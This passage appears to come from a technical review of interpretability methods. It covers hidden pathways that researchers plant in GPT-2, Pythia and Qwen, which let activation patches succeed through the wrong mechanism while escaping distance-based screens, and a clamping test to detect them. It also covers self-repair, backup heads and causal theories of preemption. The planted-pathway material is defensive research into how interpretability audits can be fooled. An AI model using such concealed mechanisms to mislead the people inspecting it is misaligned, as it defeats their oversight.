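Each planted unit watches one direction u in a later layer and computes

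a = ReLU(u·x − b)

Liu and Chen set the threshold b slightly above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, where x is the input to that layer's feed-forward block. The unit is therefore inactive on all of these prompts, and the model's answers do not change. An intervention that raises u·x above b activates the unit, which can push the model towards one of the answers.

They used four kinds of pathway:

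- *Silent* pathways consist of new units.
- *Hijack* pathways drive one existing neuron.
- *Distributed* pathways drive 64 existing neurons.
- *In-range* pathways drive 128 existing neurons but keep each within its usual range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

The first three are *unit-visible*, because at least one unit leaves its usual range. Liu and Chen could also repeat each intervention with the pathways off. If an intervention produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, they counted it as a *wrong-mechanism success*. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including ordinary patches, mean-difference patches of varying strength and several forms of alignment search.

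### Why distance is a poor warning

One way to screen for such successes is to measure how far the altered activation is from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest ones (local PCA). They scored each measure by the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success is further away than a randomly chosen genuine success. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

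On the gender task, both measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on either task. Liu and Chen suggest that with a planted pathway, a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger change. Grant and colleagues had proposed adding the unnatural part of an activation to natural activations and checking whether the output changed. This test did better in some settings, but its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

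Liu and Chen instead look at what happens after the intervention. Their test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, has three steps:

1. For each later neuron in the feed-forward blocks, record the range of values on natural prompts that lead to the same answer as the intervention.
2. Repeat the intervention, but clamp each of these neurons to its range.
3. Measure how much of the logit difference disappears, as a fraction of the typical difference on natural prompts.

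Suppose an intervention gives "she" a logit advantage of 4, and clamping reduces it to 1. If the typical advantage is 3, the contribution is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. A harmless departure contributes zero because it doesn't affect later neurons.

For unit-visible pathways, this test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on every model and task. The silent pathways were an easy case because clamping their units switches the pathways off. In-range pathways were much harder because no single neuron leaves its range. Liu and Chen therefore tried a second version, which first moves each layer's activations onto a surface fitted to nearby natural activations and then clamps them. The table gives the scores on the gender task.

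| Model | Planted pathway | Local-PCA distance | Clamping | Surface, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Distributed | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 small | In-range | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Distributed | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | In-range | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Distributed | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-6.9B | In-range | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
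| Qwen2.5-7B | Distributed | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | In-range | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The second version helped on the Pythia models but scored close to chance on GPT-2 and Qwen. The in-range scores for Qwen come from only six configurations because few had enough wrong-mechanism successes. The test clamps only feed-forward neurons at the final word, so it can miss a pathway that runs through attention heads or earlier words.

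### Searches that find the planted pathway

When an ordinary patch activates a hidden pathway, it does so by accident, but alignment search may learn to use such a pathway if that is an easy way to produce the predicted output.

On the gender task, Liu and Chen trained alignment searches on models with planted, unit-visible pathways. The planted pathway supplied more than half of the logit difference in 81% to 100% of the successful searches, depending on the model and the kind of pathway. On the agreement task, it did so in at most 7% of the successful searches in GPT-2, but in 47% to 76% of those in Qwen. Liu and Chen attribute the low share in GPT-2 to the strong natural signal for singular and plural.

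Another, *restricted* search could not use the 32 directions of greatest natural variation or the direction that alignment search had found in the unmodified model. This should have excluded most of the genuine signal. On the gender task, the restricted search still succeeded in 8% to 26% of cases with unit-visible pathways, mostly by using those pathways.

When a network has an easier hidden pathway, high interchange-intervention accuracy is poor evidence of the mechanism it uses without intervention. But Liu and Chen made their pathways strong enough to easily change an answer, and their experiment can't show how often training produces such pathways.

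### The same test on unmodified models

Liu and Chen looked for naturally occurring cases by applying the clamping test to the original models. They added the indirect-object task for every model except Pythia-1.4B. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than the typical logit difference. For ordinary patches, mean-difference patches and unrestricted alignment search, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were in Qwen.

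In Pythia-6.9B, a search that could not use the single direction of greatest variation succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of these successes was suspicious. This is more consistent with a genuine signal spread over many directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect, than with hidden pathways. Success outside the main directions is therefore not itself a warning sign.

In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task and 10 of 71 on the gender task were suspicious under the same restriction. All of them occurred when the search altered the activation at the final word, and they involved neurons that are normally active but had moved outside their range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they cannot switch off an unknown natural pathway to check. Clamping can also overstate dependence on a pathway if later layers react to the clamping.

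The low rates in the original GPT-2 and Pythia models suggest that almost no successful patch there relies on neurons outside their usual ranges. Unusual combinations of ordinary values could still be common, because the test rarely detects them. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that used unit-visible pathways, where individual neurons leave their usual ranges, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways, where only the combination of values is unusual.

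### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to report how far an intervention moved the activations. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, does this automatically. It flags a patched activation that is more than two units from the natural average, using a distance that accounts for how much each direction usually varies. It labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is below 10% of the original difference in output, and pernicious otherwise. This rule treats any successful patch outside the usual range as suspect, even if the mechanism is genuine. It also misses patches that stay near natural activations but succeed through the wrong mechanism, which were common in Liu and Chen's benchmark.

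Comparing an intervention with one at a control location is more informative. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports interventions on Gemma 3 that stayed within the activations' natural range of lengths and directions. Interventions at the next position moved the activations by a similar amount but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence. General disruption therefore can't explain the result, although a hidden pathway specific to the first position still could.

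Researchers can also choose interventions that stay near natural activations. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to alignment search that pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural ones with the intended variable values. When they repeated the price experiment on Alpaca, a small penalty brought altered activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange-intervention accuracy. In a synthetic task, directions learned with a version of the penalty worked better on unfamiliar classes.

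The penalty requires natural examples with the right combination of values, and it reduces both harmless and harmful departures. An average can also be an unnatural target. In the network with three units, the average of the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores zero and so does not count as A. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that avoids straight-line averages by moving along a curved surface fitted to natural activations. The altered activation stays on the surface, but the result depends on how well the surface fits.

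Liu and Chen instead tried penalising unnatural activity in later layers. On GPT-2's gender task with unit-visible pathways, the penalty cut the share of alignment-search successes that relied mainly on a planted pathway from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. The success rate fell modestly, from 94–98% to 87–89%. But the penalty did not fix the restricted search, where 92–100% of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways. They tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

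The result also depends on where the intervention is made and which prompts are used. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because every earlier component's contribution at a given word passes through it. However, a direction found there does not identify the component that produced it. Using similar prompts keeps the mixed state closer to both originals and brings the results of removing and restoring a component closer together. On GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues raised the correlation between the removal and restoration rankings of heads from about 0.51 to 0.919 by swapping the names in the second prompt instead of using three unrelated ones. But the test covers less of the mechanism when the prompts are more alike.

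Staying close to natural states also makes some mechanisms impossible to tell apart. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, analyse two connected components, A and B. Suppose their outputs are a and b, that b always equals a in an ordinary run, and that both are 0 on the original prompt. Two possible formulas for the network's output are

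y = a + b and y = a + b + 5a(b − a)

If we patch only A, then B recomputes its output, so b = a and the extra term is zero. If we patch only B, then a = 0 and the term is zero again. No number of single patches can therefore distinguish the formulas. Setting a to 1 while holding b at 0 does distinguish them, because the first formula gives 1 and the second gives −4, but that combination never occurs in an ordinary run.

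The second formula matters to anyone who measures B's effect once and assumes it will stay the same after A changes. Kadu and colleagues looked for this type of interaction in 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two newer Qwen models. In 171 of them, a difference of the predicted form was more than ten times larger, in mean square, when they patched both components together than when they patched one at a time. This ratio measures how easily an experiment could detect such an interaction, not how strong the interaction is.

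Kadu and colleagues then measured the interaction between two heads in the indirect-object circuit. They changed an S-inhibition head and tested whether a name mover's effect stayed the same. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, and the changes were similarly small when they repeated the test with 24 new prompts. They treat the result as exploratory, partly because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive. For this pair of heads, at least, the name mover's effect seems to stay about the same when the earlier head changes.

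## How can a test miss a cause when several pathways do the same job?

A hidden pathway can make an irrelevant component look like a cause, but a test can also miss a real cause. The simplest causal test, which lawyers call the *but-for* test, counts a component as a cause if the output would have been different without it. This test misses a real cause when something else would have produced the same output without it.

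### Three networks that defeat the but-for test

Each of these small networks has two internal activations, h₁ and h₂, and an output y. In an ordinary run, h₁ is 1. Removing an activation means setting it to zero.

| Network | Ordinary y | y without h₁ | y without h₂ | y without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination: h₂ = 1, y = max(h₁, h₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Preemption: h₂ = 1 − h₁, y = max(h₁, h₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
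| Cancellation: h₂ = −h₁, y = h₁ + h₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In *overdetermination*, several causes are active at once and each would be enough to produce the outcome. In *preemption*, one cause produces the outcome and keeps a backup from doing so. Here the backup, h₂, is zero in an ordinary run and switches on only when someone removes h₁.

Overdetermination and preemption give identical outputs in all four runs, so we can't distinguish the two networks from these removals. We can distinguish them by removing h₁ while holding h₂ at its ordinary value. The output then stays at 1 under overdetermination, where h₂ is ordinarily 1, but falls to 0 under preemption, where h₂ is ordinarily 0.

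### Which rock broke the bottle?

Philosophers came to the same experiment from a story about two children. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it clearly broke the bottle.

David Lewis proposed in 1973 that a cause need only be linked to its effect by a chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates this with two assassins, one of whom holds fire after seeing the other pull the trigger. The death does not depend on the first assassin taking aim, because the second would have fired instead. But the bullet in flight depends on the first assassin taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then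 the second assassin has stood down. The chain doesn't help with the rocks, because if Suzy's rock had vanished in mid-air, Billy's would still have broken the bottle.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of *actual causation*, meaning what caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) proposes a version in which we may hold other variables at their actual values before applying the but-for test. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because removing it makes no difference whichever variables we hold at their actual values. By the same reasoning, h₁ is a cause in the preemption network and h₂ is not.

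Freezing variables at their actual values does not separate two causes under overdetermination. In Halpern's example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would start the fire. Under the 2015 definition, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". Earlier versions count each as a cause because they also allow a test in which the arsonist did not drop the match.

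Whether lightning counts as a full cause of the fire also depends on which variables the model contains. Suppose we add three variables that record whether the fire came from lightning alone, the match alone or both. We can now hold the first two at "no" and remove the lightning. The third then changes to "no" and there is no fire, so lightning is a full cause. Similarly, whether an attention head is a full cause or only part of one could depend on how finely a researcher describes the later layers.

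### Cancellation and two meanings of "faithfulness"

In the cancellation network, h₁ raises y directly and lowers it by the same amount through h₂, so y is 0 for every value of h₁. Even a randomised experiment on h₁ would find no effect on y. Removing h₁ while holding h₂ at −1 reveals the direct pathway, because y falls from 0 to −1.

Many methods for inferring a causal graph rule out such cancellation by assuming *faithfulness*, which means that two variables are independent only if the graph has no open path between them. Under this assumption, independence rules out a causal link. The usual defence is that cancellation would be a coincidence. This defence is weaker for a trained network, because training adjusts all the weights together and could make one component offset another.

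Researchers who study circuits use "faithfulness" differently, to mean how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour by itself. The GPT-2 circuit for indirect objects scores well in this sense, since it kept 87% of the model's performance. A circuit can score well even if it leaves out every backup, because the backups contribute little while the main components are working.

### Missed causes and broken chains

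Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that these problems bias research on neural networks in a predictable direction. Outside neural networks, an effect rarely has two simultaneous causes that are each sufficient to produce it. But a layer contains thousands of neurons that act at once, and many of them are likely to have similar effects. One neuron might respond to geography and another to politics, and both might activate a third that predicts country names. On a narrow set of prompts, removing only one of the first two might change little.

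A test can miss a cause even when the pathways are only partly redundant. Suppose y is h₁ + h₂, capped at 1, and both activations are 0.9. Removing either one lowers y by 0.1, but removing both lowers it by 1. A search that tests components one at a time and keeps only those with an effect above 0.2 would discard both.

Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component has some measurable effect. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) reports that small transformers trained on an artificial recall task had a redundant code, and that removing components together could make performance collapse.

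The other part of the argument concerns chains. If C depends on B and B depends on A, it is natural to conclude that C depends on A, but this can be false. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. In equations:

duck = boulder, survive = max(1 − boulder, duck)

With the boulder present, preventing the duck changes survival from 1 to 0. Removing the boulder also changes the duck from 1 to 0. But survival is 1 with or without the boulder. (Lewis, whose definition makes causation carry along chains, insisted that the boulder does cause the survival.)

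If B depends on A and C depends on B, then C also depends on A when every path from A to C runs through B and A can set B to any of its values. Mueller expects these conditions to be rare for neurons and attention heads. The whole residual stream can be such a bottleneck, but it holds so much information that identifying it as one explains little.

A circuit that keeps only components with an effect on the final answer can therefore omit the steps that activate them. Earlier researchers had found a feature in the fourth layer of Pythia 70M that helps the model continue numbered lists, but their circuit had nothing feeding into it. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's answer. This search found features earlier in the model that detected particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing lists. It also found features for numbered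 citations, probably because of the text sampled. Including every local cause would soon make a circuit unreadable, so Mueller recommends keeping some of them and testing on more varied data.

### How much do other components restore?

Preemption occurs in language models, where researchers call it *self-repair*. After an ablation, later components change and restore part of the lost effect. McGrath and colleagues named one form the Hydra effect. They studied a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

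After the replacement, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late feed-forward blocks lowered the probability of the model's top answer less than before. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost support for the answer. The researchers who found backup heads in GPT-2 had suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because this model was trained without it.

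Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads and used general text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

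Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head. On some words it exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head. Two sources stood out:

- *Rescaling.* Before producing its output, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, which enlarges everything left in it. If the divisor shrinks by 2%, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3. By a rough measure, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect.
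- *Less erasure.* Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but they differed between prompts.

Neither source's explanation requires a component dedicated to stepping in after damage. Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of putting the network into states it never normally reaches. They also suggest that each layer may reduce whatever error the earlier layers left. A later head could then do a job simply because an earlier one had not.

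### Backups or counterweights?

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argued that self-repair is not a reaction to the ablation at all. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, the "core", accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of simply removing the core's signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (its ordinary value) through 0 (halfway between true and false) to −1 (its value for the opposite statement). For each of 81 later neurons and other directions, they fitted a straight line:

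contribution to the verdict = own + γλ

With own = 1 and γ = −3, the contribution is −2 in an ordinary run and +1 when the core's signal is gone. A researcher who compared only those two states would think a backup had switched on, although the same rule applied in both.

The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52 of those 68, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the cases they checked, much less than in the earlier study. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, all with negative slopes.

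This is good evidence that much self-repair is gradual, but a negative slope does not show that a component was working against the answer beforehand. With own = 1.5 and γ = −1, the contribution is +0.5 in an ordinary run and +1.5 without the core's signal, as one would expect from a partly active backup. The GPT-2 backup heads seem closer to this case. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing three name movers raised the heads' combined direct contribution to the right name from 0.57 to 1.68. The main evidence for counterweights also comes from a single true-or-false task, and the researchers chose the 81 directions because they were linked to words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical.

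### Removing the main circuit to expose its backups

Whatever the reason for the change, a backup is easier to find once the main components are gone. This is the idea behind conditional co-ablation, a method from July 2026. The researcher supplies a set S of main components. For every other component u, the method measures how much removing u changes the output, first with S present and then with S removed:

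score(u) = size of u's effect without S − size of u's effect with S

If we add an activation h₃ that is always zero and does nothing to the preemption network, h₂ and h₃ look the same in an ordinary run. Both are zero, and removing either one or changing it slightly doesn't affect y. With h₁ as S, the two can be distinguished. After h₁ is removed, removing h₂ lowers y from 1 to 0, while removing h₃ changes nothing, so h₂ scores 1 and h₃ scores 0. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses a similar example to prove that no score based only on a component's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it from the intact network can always tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

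The main test used GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, with the three name-mover heads as S. Earlier work had identified eight backups among the other 141 heads. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a random backup above a random non-backup from those 141 heads, where 0.5 is chance.

| What the ranking uses | Probability |
|---|---|
| Best score from the intact model | 0.665 |
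| Effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect after removing the name movers | 0.941 |
| Growth in effect after removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage | 0.40 |

The last row is a control showing that general damage does not expose these backups. Rescaling was not responsible either, since preventing it raised the main result to 0.983.

To test whether the selected heads carried out the repair, the researchers removed the name movers and held the eight highest-scoring heads at their ordinary outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups and 0.27 for random heads. The method had presumably found some helpful heads that were not among the known backups.

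The results beyond this circuit are weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with higher scores tended to contribute more to repair, but the average rank correlation was only about 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to a circuit for repeating earlier text always worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the next most strongly involved heads in only five.

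### "Necessary", "sufficient" and "the mechanism"

Whether a component is necessary depends on what else is allowed to change. In the preemption network, h₁ is not necessary for an output of 1 if h₂ can respond, but it is necessary if h₂ stays at zero. A claim of necessity should specify whether the researcher let the rest of the network react. A claim of sufficiency should specify whether the later steps the component relies on are intact, because restoring the component brings back the output only if they are.

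"The mechanism" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean the pathway that produced an answer or every pathway that could have produced it. The name movers reasonably explain how GPT-2 small ordinarily copies the right name. But removing three of them lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, so 89% of it remained. Removing the ability would require finding the backups too.

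*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes components that are neither necessary nor sufficient as a key difficulty in finding the causes of complex events. The earlier network computes the same answer in five places and outputs the majority. When all five agree, changing one or two does not affect the output. By Halpern's 2015 definition, any three of the five together are a cause.

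Testing sets of components soon requires a lot of computation. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets in all. Conditional co-ablation avoids this search by testing components against one chosen set. When that set is the name movers, the method takes 284 runs over the prompts. For the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, it took six minutes on one graphics processor. However, somebody has to choose the set, and removing components one at a time doesn't help them choose when two causes are equally active.

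Mueller suggests also activating components on inputs where they are normally inactive, which would find either cause in the overdetermination network. Another compromise is a greedy search, which adds one component at a time, choosing whichever has the largest effect. In the majority network, no single change affects the output, so the search would have no basis for its first choice. In a language model, each change would usually shift the probabilities at least slightly, and these shifts could guide the search.
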